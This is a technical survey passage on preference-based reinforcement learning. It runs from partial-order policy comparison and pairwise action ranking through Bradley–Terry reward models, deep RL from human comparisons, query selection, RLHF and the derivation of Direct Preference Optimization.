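Akrour's robots turned the judge's rankings back into numbers by fitting a utility function to them. Around the same time, four computer scientists in Darmstadt and Marburg tried to train an agent that never assigns a score to a trajectory. In 2011, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, showed how an agent can learn from comparisons between pairs of actions. A year later, Fürnkranz and colleagues added a theory of what it means for one policy to be better than another when a judge cannot rank all the outcomes.

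### Pairs that a judge cannot rank

Numerical returns rank every pair of trajectories as better, worse or equal, but people's judgements may not. Suppose one cancer patient ends treatment with a tumour of size 1 after toxicity peaked at 3, and another ends with a tumour of size 3 after toxicity peaked at 1. An oncologist may reasonably decline to say which treatment went better.

Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore assume only a *partial order*. Write $\tau \succeq \tau'$ for "$\tau$ is at least as good as $\tau'$". This may hold in one direction, in both or in neither, which gives three relations:

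$$\begin{aligned}
\tau \succ \tau' &\iff \tau \succeq \tau' \text{ but not } \tau' \succeq \tau &&\text{(strict preference)}\\
\tau \sim \tau' &\iff \tau \succeq \tau' \text{ and } \tau' \succeq \tau &&\text{(indifference)}\\
\tau \perp \tau' &\iff \text{neither } \tau \succeq \tau' \text{ nor } \tau' \succeq \tau &&\text{(incomparability)}
\end{aligned}$$

A small improvement can distinguish indifference from incomparability. If the oncologist were indifferent between the two patients' results, lowering the first patient's peak toxicity from 3 to 2.9 would make the first result preferable. If the results are incomparable, the same change may leave them so, because 2.9 is still much more toxic than the second patient's 1, and the first patient's tumour is still much smaller. Numerical scores cannot represent this, because the two original results would need equal scores, and the improved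 result would then have to score higher than both.

### Comparing policies without an average

The same policy can lead to different trajectories by chance. Ordinary reinforcement learning deals with this by averaging the returns. Fürnkranz and colleagues have no returns to average, so they compare the probabilities of the outcomes directly.

This is easy when the outcomes form a complete ranking. A chess player who wins 50% of games and draws 30% is better than one who wins 40% and draws 30%, however many draws a win is worth. The first player is more likely to win and more likely to get at least a draw (80% against 70%). This is called *stochastic dominance*. One distribution dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a probability of that outcome or a better one.

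In a partial order, "that outcome or something better" leaves out everything incomparable to it. Fürnkranz and colleagues adopt a generalisation that the mathematician Massey proposed in 1987, which uses *increasing sets*. A set of outcomes is increasing if, for each of its members, it also contains everything at least as good. To turn any set $\Gamma$ into an increasing one, add whatever is missing:

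$$\Gamma^{\uparrow} = \{\tau : \tau \succeq \tau' \text{ for some } \tau' \in \Gamma\}$$

One distribution then dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability to every increasing set in some chosen family. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest using all sets of the form "at least as good as $\tau$", together with the empty set and the set of all outcomes.

They illustrate this with four outcomes, A to D. Policy $P$ produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and policy $P'$ with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. A could be a large tumour with high toxicity, B a small tumour with high toxicity, C a large tumour with low toxicity, and D a small tumour with low toxicity. D is then the best outcome and A the worst, while B and C are incomparable.

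| Increasing set | Members | Probability under $P$ | Probability under $P'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as good as A | A, B, C, D | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| At least as good as B | B, D | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| At least as good as C | C, D | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| At least as good as D | D | 0.5 | 0.1 |

$P$'s probability is never lower, so it dominates. A third policy produces A and B with probability 0.1 each and C with probability 0.8. Its chance of a result at least as good as C is 0.8, which is higher than $P$'s, but its chance of one at least as good as B is only 0.1, which is lower, so neither policy dominates the other.

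### A missing set

The table leaves out one increasing set, B, C and D together, which covers every result but the worst. A cautious policy might lead to B or C with equal probability, and a gamble to A or D with equal probability. Both give a 0.5 chance of at least B and a 0.5 chance of at least C, but only the gamble can lead to D. The gamble therefore dominates by the suggested test, even though half of its patients get the worst result and none of the cautious policy's patients do.

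With the missing set included, the two policies are incomparable, because the cautious one avoids A with certainty and the gamble does so only half the time. The larger family also has a useful property. If a policy passes the test on every increasing set, its expected score is at least as high as the other's under any scores that respect the order, so a disagreement over the value of a death could never reverse the verdict. The smaller family doesn't guarantee this. With scores of 0 for A, 0.9 for B and C, and 1 for D, the cautious policy averages 0.9 and the gamble 0.5. (In the original example, $P$ passes the stricter test too, by 0.9 to 0.6.)

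Massey proved that dominance is transitive under two technical conditions, which roughly require the family to be rich enough to distinguish different outcomes and different distributions. An order on trajectories therefore gives an order on policies, but again only a partial one.

### More than one best policy

In this framework, a policy is optimal if no other policy dominates it. Several policies can be optimal at once, as $P$ and the third policy would be if they were the only candidates. A doctor would then have to choose between them on other grounds. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) later showed that there may also be no unique optimal policy in preference-based reinforcement learning in general, if preferences between trajectories are deterministic.

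The order on policies also gives a ranking of actions. An action is optimal in a given state if at least one optimal policy takes it there. Once all the optimal policies are removed, the second-best actions are those taken by policies that no other remaining policy dominates. Repeating this step ranks the rest.

However, combining optimal actions doesn't always give an optimal policy. One good treatment may start with heavy doses and then stop, while another starts gently and gets heavier. An agent that starts like the first and continues like the second could give heavy doses throughout. Fürnkranz and colleagues' algorithm relies on preferences between single actions, but they left open when an agent can build a globally optimal policy from such preferences.

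### Trying actions in pairs

The algorithm extends *approximate policy iteration*, a method that Lagoudakis and Parr had published in 2003. It needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Starting from a random policy, it repeats these steps:

1. Sample a set of states.
2. In each state, take a pair of actions, such as a dose of 0.4 and a dose of 0.7. Simulate what happens if the agent takes the first action and then follows its current policy, and do the same for the second. Each such simulation is a *roll-out*.
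3. Compare the resulting trajectories over several roll-outs. If one action does significantly better, store the preference as a training example. Do this for all pairs of actions.
4. Train a model on the stored examples to rank the actions in any state. The new policy takes the action at the top of the ranking.

The loop ends when the policy stops changing much or after a fixed number of rounds, which was ten in the experiments.

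With roll-outs, the judge doesn't have to foresee an action's consequences, because she compares finished trajectories. Roll-outs also simplify credit assignment. Both trajectories start in the same state and follow the same policy after the first action, so any consistent difference between them must come from that action.

The original method learned less from the same roll-outs because it stored an example only if one action was significantly better than all the others. Otherwise, it discarded the results for that state. Suppose that doses of 0.7 and 1.0 work equally well for a patient and both work better than 0.1 and 0.4. There is no single best dose, so the original method stores nothing. The preference-based version stores four preferences, since each higher dose beats each lower one. It can also learn from two bad actions if one is clearly worse.

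### Ranking by votes

The model in step 4 is a *label ranker*, which learns to order a fixed set of labels for each new case. Here the labels are the actions and the cases are the states. Cheng and colleagues used *learning by pairwise comparison*, which trains a separate classifier for every pair of actions. This requires $k(k-1)/2$ classifiers for $k$ actions, or 136 for 17 actions.

In a new state, the classifier for actions $i$ and $j$ gives a number $f_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, its vote for $i$, and the rest of the vote, $1 - f_{ij}$, goes to $j$. The ranker adds up each action's votes:

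$$F(i) = \sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij}$$

Suppose there are three doses. The classifiers score the low dose 0.3 against the medium one and 0.6 against the high one, and they score the medium dose 0.8 against the high one. The totals are 0.9 for low, 1.5 for medium and 0.6 for high, so the agent chooses the medium dose. The agent could also use the ranking to explore promising alternatives, such as the low dose, which comes second.

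These votes are numbers too, but they measure only how strongly the examples favour one action over another, not how good an outcome is. The ranker always produces a complete ranking, so even if the judge left two doses incomparable in some state, it puts one above the other, based on examples from other states and on how each dose compares with the rest. The theory allows several optimal policies, but the algorithm returns only one, although nobody has stated a preference for it over the others.

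### The pendulum and the car

Cheng and colleagues first tested the method on two problems with ordinary numerical rewards, because the original method needs them. In the inverted pendulum problem, the agent had to keep a pole upright on a cart for more than 100 seconds. In mountain car, it had to reach the goal in fewer than 75 steps.

Each problem normally has three actions: push left, push right or do nothing. The researchers added versions with 5, 9 and 17 actions, in which the forces are closer together and one action is less often clearly the best. They also added random noise to every action. For each version and method, they tried 75 combinations of settings, ten times each.

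They compared three methods. The first was the original, which learns only the best action. The second stored examples in the same cases as the first, but gave them to a label ranker as preferences for the best action over each of the others. The third was the full preference-based method. As the number of actions grew, the third method succeeded significantly more often than the other two, and it usually needed fewer simulated steps to reach a given success rate. The highest success rates of the other two fell with more actions, while the third's stayed about the same. Since the second method also used a label ranker, the third's advantage must come mainly from its extra preferences.

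Fürnkranz and colleagues also counted how much of the data each approach could use:

| Task | Actions | States used: best action only | States used: all pairs | Possible preferences used: best action only | Possible preferences used: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% | 16% | 58% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
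| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% | 9% | 31% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

In a further experiment, the agent tried only two randomly chosen actions in each state and visited more states instead. This produces fewer preferences from the same amount of simulation. With five actions, ten sets of roll-outs yield up to 20 preferences if they cover every action in two states, but at most 5 if they cover one pair in each of five states. When the researchers compared success at equal numbers of preferences, however, they saw no clear difference between the two approaches. An agent that asks a human to judge one pair at a time would therefore lose little by spreading its questions over many states.

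These results show that comparisons can be useful even when numerical rewards are available. Because the rewards ranked everything, the results don't show how well the method works with a partial order.

### Cancer treatment without the −60

The second study did use a partial order. It returned to the simulated cancer trial, in which Zhao and colleagues had scored a death at −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced all the scores with a rule for comparing two treatment histories:

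- If one patient survives and the other dies, the survivor's history is better.
- If both die, the histories are incomparable.
- If both survive, one history is at least as good as the other if neither its highest toxicity over the six months nor its final tumour size is greater. If each is better on one criterion, they are incomparable.

The last rule is *Pareto dominance*, which needs no exchange rate between toxicity and tumour size.

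For training, the researchers simulated 1,000 patients with random starting values between 0 and 2 for tumour size and toxicity. The monthly dose could be 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0. They left out a dose of zero because doctors commonly keep patients on some chemotherapy to prevent a relapse. For each pair of doses in a state, the program simulated ten pairs of histories and counted the wins for each dose. It stored a preference if the difference was significant at the 0.1 level in a sign test. When all ten pairs are comparable, this takes eight wins in a one-sided test or nine in a two-sided test.

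They tested the learned policy on 200 new patients against the four constant doses and a policy that chose doses at random. None of the six policies beat another on both average final tumour size and highest toxicity. On toxicity, the learned policy fell between the random policy and the constant dose of 0.4. Unlike the random policy, it also did better than randomly assigning patients to the constant doses could, in any proportions.

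The researchers then calculated each patient's chance of surviving the whole treatment under each policy and ranked the policies. The learned policy had the best average rank, and the differences were statistically significant at the 0.05 level. But ranks don't show how many more patients would survive. The study also didn't include a policy trained on Zhao's rewards, so it shows that an agent can find a good treatment without the −60, but not that the agent finds a better one than it would with the −60.

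### What decided between the doses

Although toxicity and tumour size usually move in opposite directions, the program found enough preferences to learn from, probably because some patients died. Death is the only random event in this model, so for a given policy the ten pairs of histories differ only in who dies. Suppose that 60% of patients die after one dose and 10% after another, and that the survivors' results are incomparable. On average, 5.4 of the ten pairs will favour the safer dose and 0.4 the other, and a result of five to nil is enough for a preference.

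An exchange rate between toxicity and tumour size still affects the result, since the risk of death depends on their sum. But this rate comes from the simulated disease rather than the designer's values, which is an improvement if the disease model is accurate.

Counting wins has a drawback, though, because every win counts the same. Imagine a dose that leaves survivors slightly better off on both criteria but kills 10% of patients, where the alternative kills 1%. The riskier dose wins about nine pairs in ten, so the program would prefer it. Under stochastic dominance the two would be incomparable, since the riskier dose gives a better chance of the best result but a worse chance of survival. In the cancer model such a case is unlikely, as lower toxicity and a smaller tumour also reduce the risk of death. But the example shows that the algorithm doesn't carry out the comparison that the theory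 defines. (Majority counts can even run in a circle, with each of three actions beating the next.)

A programmed rule, not a doctor, made all these comparisons. The designers still had to decide that the highest toxicity mattered rather than the average, and that tumour size mattered only at the end. A doctor might also rank many pairs that the rule leaves unranked, for instance when one option gives a much smaller tumour but slightly more toxicity. No doctor could make all the comparisons, though. Four doses make six pairs, and each pair takes ten comparisons, so even one state from each of the 1,000 patients would require 60,000 judgements per round.

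### Learning from annotated chess games

Annotated chess games offer expert judgements on that scale. The annotators have no time limit and can consult colleagues, books or computers. But the algorithm of Fürnkranz and colleagues doesn't suit chess well, because it needs new comparisons for each new policy and the annotations are fixed. Roll-outs with an imperfect policy are also rather unreliable in chess.

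Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* (2012), therefore went back to a utility function. The chess program Cuckoo rates positions with a weighted sum of 16 features, such as material difference and king safety. They discarded its weights and learned new ones from annotations with a ranking support-vector machine, the kind of method that Akrour and colleagues used for their robots. If an annotator had marked one move as good and another in the same position as a mistake, the position after the good move had to score higher.

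A database of more than five million games contained 86,767 annotated ones, which yielded about 190,000 usable preferences between moves. Fewer than 0.2% of these directly contradicted one another. The learned program generally played better the more preferences it had seen, and clearly better than a version with random weights, which had a rating of 2332. But it stayed well below the original program, at 2966. (On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about five games in eight.)

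In *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014) then added judgements of positions, such as "White has a slight advantage". They compared only positions from the same game, because what one annotator calls a decisive advantage another may call moderate. This produced 5.05 million preferences, and the program trained on them played much better than one trained on moves alone. But adding more data beyond the first tenth of the games made little difference.

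The researchers noticed that the program undervalued the pieces and suspected a gap in the annotations. Experts comment on interesting positions and rarely bother to note that a player who has lost a queen for nothing is losing, so the program had few examples to teach it what a queen is worth. To test this, the researchers took positions that annotators had marked as decisive and removed another piece from the losing side. The new positions had to be even worse for that side, which gave up to 3.41 million additional preferences. Programs trained with these beat all the others, but the original hand-tuned weights were still better.

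Wirth and colleagues report that the best results in this line of work required 2.12 million preferences. A quarter of the annotated games provides about that many when the artificial positions are included, and the improvement levelled off at that point.

The annotators were experts and rarely contradicted each other directly, so random error can't be the main reason for the gap in the program's knowledge. The positions they chose to judge were unrepresentative, and collecting more judgements of the same kind did not help. An agent that chooses its own queries could avoid this problem, as long as it also asks about cases that a person would consider too obvious to judge.

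### Ranking actions or ranking policies

Akrour's method learns one global ranking of policies, while Fürnkranz and colleagues' method learns a local ranking of actions for each state. The two methods therefore need different things from a simulator and from a judge.

The local method must return to the same state repeatedly and try a different action each time. This is easy in a simulation, very hard with a robot that has just fallen over, and impossible with a patient. The method also needs a limited set of actions, because the number of classifiers grows with the square of the number of actions. Akrour's 2011 and 2012 methods don't need a simulator, because the robot only has to run a policy from the start and record what happens. But they run many policies that the judge never sees, and they need a policy with a manageable number of adjustable parameters.

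Akrour's methods require far less work from the judge. APRIL needed only about 15 comparisons on a version of the cancer problem, whereas the local method compares every pair of actions in every sampled state and starts again after each change of policy. In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz reduced the number of comparisons by applying a preference between two trajectories to later states that occur in both, but this sometimes attributes the difference to the wrong action.

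On the other hand, the local method lets a judge decline to compare a pair, which then adds no training example. In Akrour's framework every trajectory has a score, so any two are comparable, even if the judge answers "neither better nor worse". Most later methods also learned utility functions. As of 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of none of these that could produce a set of optimal policies from incomparable outcomes. The only method they found that handled such outcomes at all, by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, treated them as equally good.

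## How do comparisons become a reward for a neural network?

Since 2017, most researchers have returned to numerical rewards by training a *reward model*, usually a neural network, to score each step the agent takes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises those scores. The judge only makes comparisons, so the method needs an assumption that links the scores to her answers. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

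### Turning answers into scores

A query in this work usually shows two short pieces of behaviour, or *segments*, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The utility of a segment is the sum of its step scores, $U(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$. (Whether people really judge by such a sum is a separate question.) The model assumes that the judge prefers $\sigma_1$ with probability

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{U(\sigma_1)}}{e^{U(\sigma_1)} + e^{U(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(\sigma_1)-U(\sigma_2))}}$$

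If the segments' utilities are 2 and 1, she picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. If the utilities are equal, she picks each with probability 50%. Chess ratings similarly use the difference in points to predict who will win.

Training runs the formula backwards. The network starts with arbitrary scores, predicts the judge's answers and adjusts its weights to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*:

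$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{answers}} \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose the network gave the first segment a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the judge chooses it and $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if she chooses the other. Training raises the chosen segment's utility and lowers the other's. The size of the gradient on each utility equals the probability the network gave to the opposite answer, so a surprising answer changes the utilities more than an expected one. A tie counts as half a choice for each segment, which moves the utilities closer together.

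The size of a gap depends on how often the judge picks each side. If she saw the same pair 100 times and chose the first segment 73 times, a gap of 1 would fit best. In practice she sees most pairs once, so the network has to generalise from similar ones.

In principle, how often a judge prefers one outcome to another determines the gap between their scores, which a ranking alone cannot do. The scores can then show, for example, how much risk of death a cure is worth. But this works only if the judge sometimes makes the opposite choice. If an oncologist always prefers a stable tumour to a death, a wider gap between the two scores always fits her answers better, and only the restrictions that the designers put on the network keep the score for a death finite.

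### What the answers leave open

Adding 5 to both utilities in the example, to get 7 and 6, leaves the prediction at 73% because the formula uses only the difference. Doubling the original utilities instead, to get 4 and 2, raises it to 88%. The answers can therefore determine the differences between utilities but not their absolute level.

Even the gaps between utilities are ambiguous. A judge with utilities of 4 and 2 gives the same answers as one with utilities of 2 and 1 who makes fewer mistakes than the model expects. We can't tell from the answers alone whether a judge has a strong preference or is unusually careful.

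Researchers deal with this by convention. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, map every step score into the range from −1 to 1. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, claim only to recover one of the reward functions that would produce the same preferences as the judge's true reward.

The arbitrary level does no harm as long as every trajectory has the same length. Otherwise it can change what the agent learns. Imagine a robot that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. With no discounting, a run of 10 steps and a run of 50 steps both return 1. Now add a constant to the reward for every step:

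| Added to each step | Return after 10 steps | Return after 50 steps | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No reason to hurry |
| +0.1 | 2 | 6 | To dawdle |
| −0.1 | 0 | −4 | To hurry |

If the judge compares only 25-step segments, all three versions predict the same answers, because the constant adds the same 2.5 (or −2.5) to the total reward of both segments.

A related problem appears when the true reward is a constant penalty for each step until the task is done. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, note that fixed-length segments are then harmful if a program stands in for the human judge. With a penalty of 1 per step, every 50-step segment totals −50, so the program rates every pair a tie.

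### Short clips and many answers

The study that brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted non-experts to train agents on tasks far more complex than those of Akrour's robots, with no hand-made features. Three processes run at the same time:

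1. The agent acts, and a standard algorithm improves its policy using the current reward model.
2. The program picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person as video clips.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons the program has kept.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell", and the program discarded pairs marked "can't tell". An answer took three to five seconds on average. Longer clips improved the reward model more per clip but less per frame, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which people did not spend most of their time working out what was happening.

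The two clips usually start from different states, which makes them harder to compare fairly. To address this, the researchers told the judges to "select the one in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

They also changed the Bradley–Terry formula to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. A gap of 1 then gives a prediction of 71% instead of 73%, and the prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the gap. This allows for mistakes on easy pairs, which Akrour's ridge noise model did not.

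To choose queries, the program trains three reward models on different random samples of the judge's answers. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each model predict the judge's choice, and shows her the pairs on which the predictions differ most. This takes far less computation than calculating the expected utility of selection, which Akrour's APRIL approximated. But it measures only uncertainty, so it can select pairs that have no bearing on what the agent should do next.

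All runs had the same length. In the original robot tasks, a run ended when the robot fell over. Christiano and colleagues replaced this with a penalty that the agent had to learn from comparisons, because the end of a run reveals information about the task. Equal lengths also make the arbitrary level of the rewards harmless, since adding a constant to every reward changes every run's total by the same amount.

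### Where people beat the built-in reward

The researchers tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human answers per task were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as answers from a program that always preferred the clip with more reward. With 1,400 of the program's answers, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. This may be because the reward model gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later, so the agent is rewarded sooner.

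On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, human judges did much better than the program. The researchers had told the judges to prefer the robot when it stood upright. The built-in reward also had a bonus for standing upright, but the bonus was less useful.

The seven Atari games were harder. Here the reward model worked from screen images, with the score blacked out, and people gave 5,500 answers per game. Their answers were usually about as useful as the same number from the program, or slightly less so, and often matched a program that gave 40% fewer. Results varied a good deal between games:

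- In the racing game Enduro, human judges beat the built-in reward. The game rewards a player for passing other cars, which an agent that moves at random rarely manages. People also gave it credit for getting closer to them.
- In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent trained by people never got past the first level. Short clips of this game are confusing, which may be why.
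- In Breakout and Space Invaders, even the program's answers never brought the agent up to the level of the true reward, although it improved substantially.

Each result from human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between those results and the program's mean little. For two of the robot tasks, the judge was one of the researchers.

The method's real purpose is to teach tasks that have no built-in reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 answers, given in less than an hour. An agent in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300 answers.

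People in these experiments followed instructions rather than their own tastes. For the one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. The designers still had to specify the task, but they could do it in words, without putting a number on each part. They also had to drop the original reward's penalty for large turning forces in the joints, because people can't see those forces in a video.

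When the researchers collected all the answers at the start instead of throughout training, the results were poor. The agent soon reached situations that the answers didn't cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same rally endlessly.

### Getting more from each answer

At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36 in 2017, compared with about $25 for the computing. Christiano and colleagues therefore saw little to gain from reducing the number of answers further. Other researchers disagreed, because someone training a household robot can't hire contractors. Akrour added that the contractors shared the work on each task, which doesn't work if the aim is to learn one person's preferences.

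Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made two changes. One deals with a problem familiar from Akrour's experiments: early in training, every clip is bad. Before asking anything, PEBBLE lets the agent explore by itself, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest state in the agent's memory, so the reward is high when the agent is somewhere new. So the first clips the judge sees show a variety of movements.

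The other change lets the agent reuse its past experience. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, because the scores attached to old behaviour go out of date whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE stores all of the agent's past behaviour and rescores it after each update. The rescoring takes computing time, which *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes as the method's main limitation.

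On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 answers from a program and matched an agent trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method could not match its own true-reward counterpart even with 2,100 answers. The researchers also acted as judges and taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in the 2017 study. This comparison is rough because both teams show their backflips on video and give no measure of quality. A two-legged robot trained on the built-in reward got top scores by walking on one leg, but with 200 human answers it learned to use both.

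Later methods fill in missing answers or learn from data that nobody has judged. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe one that uses the reward model's prediction as the answer when its confidence is very high. Metcalf and colleagues use everything the agent does to train part of the reward model to predict what will happen after each action. With 50 answers on a four-legged walking task, their best version reached 65% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE reached 38% with 50 answers and 56% with 500. The gain was smaller on other tasks, such as two-legged walking, where their method reached 66% with 50 answers and PEBBLE reached 74% with 500.

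### Questions the agent has no use for

The evidence for choosing queries by disagreement was weak from the start. Christiano and colleagues found that it made performance worse on some tasks. Lee and colleagues found that it helped on the harder four-legged task but did no better than random choice on two simpler ones.

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) had an agent cross a square to reach a goal and plotted the segments that different methods chose to show the judge. Many of these came from places where the current policy no longer went. The judge's answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they told the agent little about its next decision. For example, a robot trying to pick up a block would get little immediate help from a question about something it did an hour ago in another part of the room.

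Their remedy is to choose at random from only the most recent trajectories, typically the last ten. The full method, QPA, also has the agent practise more on recent experience and cuts each judged segment into many shorter training examples. All the answers came from a program:

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
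| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

The figures are average returns over five runs, and on some tasks the runs differed widely. Hu and colleagues also tried restricting PEBBLE's queries to recent segments on three tasks, with no other change. Its performance improved considerably on all three, so the choice of queries accounts for at least part of the gain. When they took 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's whole history, performance fell.

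Akrour agrees that choosing pairs by disagreement leads to too much exploration, since the agent doesn't need a reward model that is accurate everywhere. But he describes Hu and colleagues' remedy as pure exploitation and asks whether people could rank the pairs it selects. Two recent clips from the same policy tend to look alike, and judges make most of their mistakes on pairs of similar quality. Hu and colleagues' experiments may overstate how well the method would work with people, because the comparisons came from a program that adds up the true reward and never has this difficulty.

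Changing where the agent goes can also produce more useful clips. Liang and colleagues give the agent a bonus for visiting states on which the reward models disagree, and reduce the bonus as training goes on. On a task where a robot arm has to push an object into a hole, the bonus raised the success rate from 80% to 90% with 5,000 answers and from 80% to 100% with 10,000.

### How many comparisons does it take?

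| Method | Task | Comparisons | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012–2014 | Small problems and simple robots | 2 to 24 | Programs and the researchers |
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 700 | Mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors |
| Lee and colleagues | New behaviours, such as a backflip | 50 to 200 | The researchers |
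| Lee and colleagues | Walking and running | 1,400 | Program |
| Liang and colleagues | Robot arm | 500 to 10,000 | Program |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Walking and running | 50 to 500 | Program |

These numbers come from different problems, so comparing them doesn't measure progress. The early methods had a few well-chosen features or a short list of states, while a deep reward model has to learn what matters. The queries also differ in length. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's team but needed less than ten times as much human time, because their judges watched clips of a second or two instead of whole trajectories.

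*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) tests comparisons against a form of sparse labelling that takes less time per query, and accounts for the difference by measuring feedback in minutes instead of queries. After 20 minutes of feedback, agents trained on comparisons still performed considerably better. But plain comparisons had no obvious effect on how safely the agents behaved, since nothing in them marked safety as a separate requirement.

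The number of answers needed is still a central concern in 2026. Nabail and colleagues report that existing methods use data poorly, especially early in training. In their method, the agent plans ahead with a learned model of its surroundings and favours trajectories that look promising or uncertain. On average, it learned robot-arm tasks from less experience than competing methods, again with a program making the comparisons.

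*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the reward model. On two simulated walking-robot tasks, the scores that a Bradley–Terry model learned from comparisons bunched in the middle of the range, while the true rewards were spread out. An agent that used these scores did much worse than one that used the true rewards. The paper's alternative method first learns, without any rewards, how the agent's actions affect its future, then uses comparisons only to identify which of many possible goals the judge has in mind. It did as well as or better than earlier methods with substantially fewer comparisons.

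Methods for choosing the right questions are also still unreliable. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares choosing questions by disagreement with choosing them at random on 12 tasks. When choosing by disagreement, the paper's own method matched or beat the other algorithms on most tasks, but it failed so badly on two that its overall result looked worse than with random choice. The main experiments used only simulated answers. The paper also tried answers from a crowd of human judges and suggests that these may mix several patterns of preference, which are difficult to capture with its algorithms.

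Some researchers have stopped asking people for comparisons. *SPLC* (2026), a study of robots that move through crowds, argues that people struggle to give enough accurate feedback on complex tasks, and generates its preferences automatically from a set of criteria. This removes the need to collect human answers, but somebody has to write the criteria, which is close to the work comparisons were meant to avoid.

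### From video clips to written responses

The same loss trains reward models for language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the judge sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, and chooses the better one. Calling the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$, the loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

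where $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, except that the reward model gives one score to the whole response instead of one to each step. A constant added to every score therefore no longer favours longer or shorter responses.

However, the judge compares only responses to the same prompt, so her answers leave the overall level of the scores for each prompt undetermined. For example, they don't show whether a good poem is better than a good recipe.

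Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. Developers first train a language model on examples of good responses, then have it write pairs of responses for people to compare. The reward model often starts as a copy of this language model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning changes the language model's policy $\pi$ to maximise

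$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. Without this term, the policy could drift toward responses that the reward model scores unreliably, or settle on a few high-scoring responses.

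### Skipping the reward model

This procedure involves several large networks, and the language model has to keep writing new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), starts from a known result. The policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

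Each response becomes more or less likely than before depending on its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible responses, equally likely at first, with rewards of 2 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the higher-reward response 73% of the time. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 raises this to 88%, as would doubling both rewards instead.

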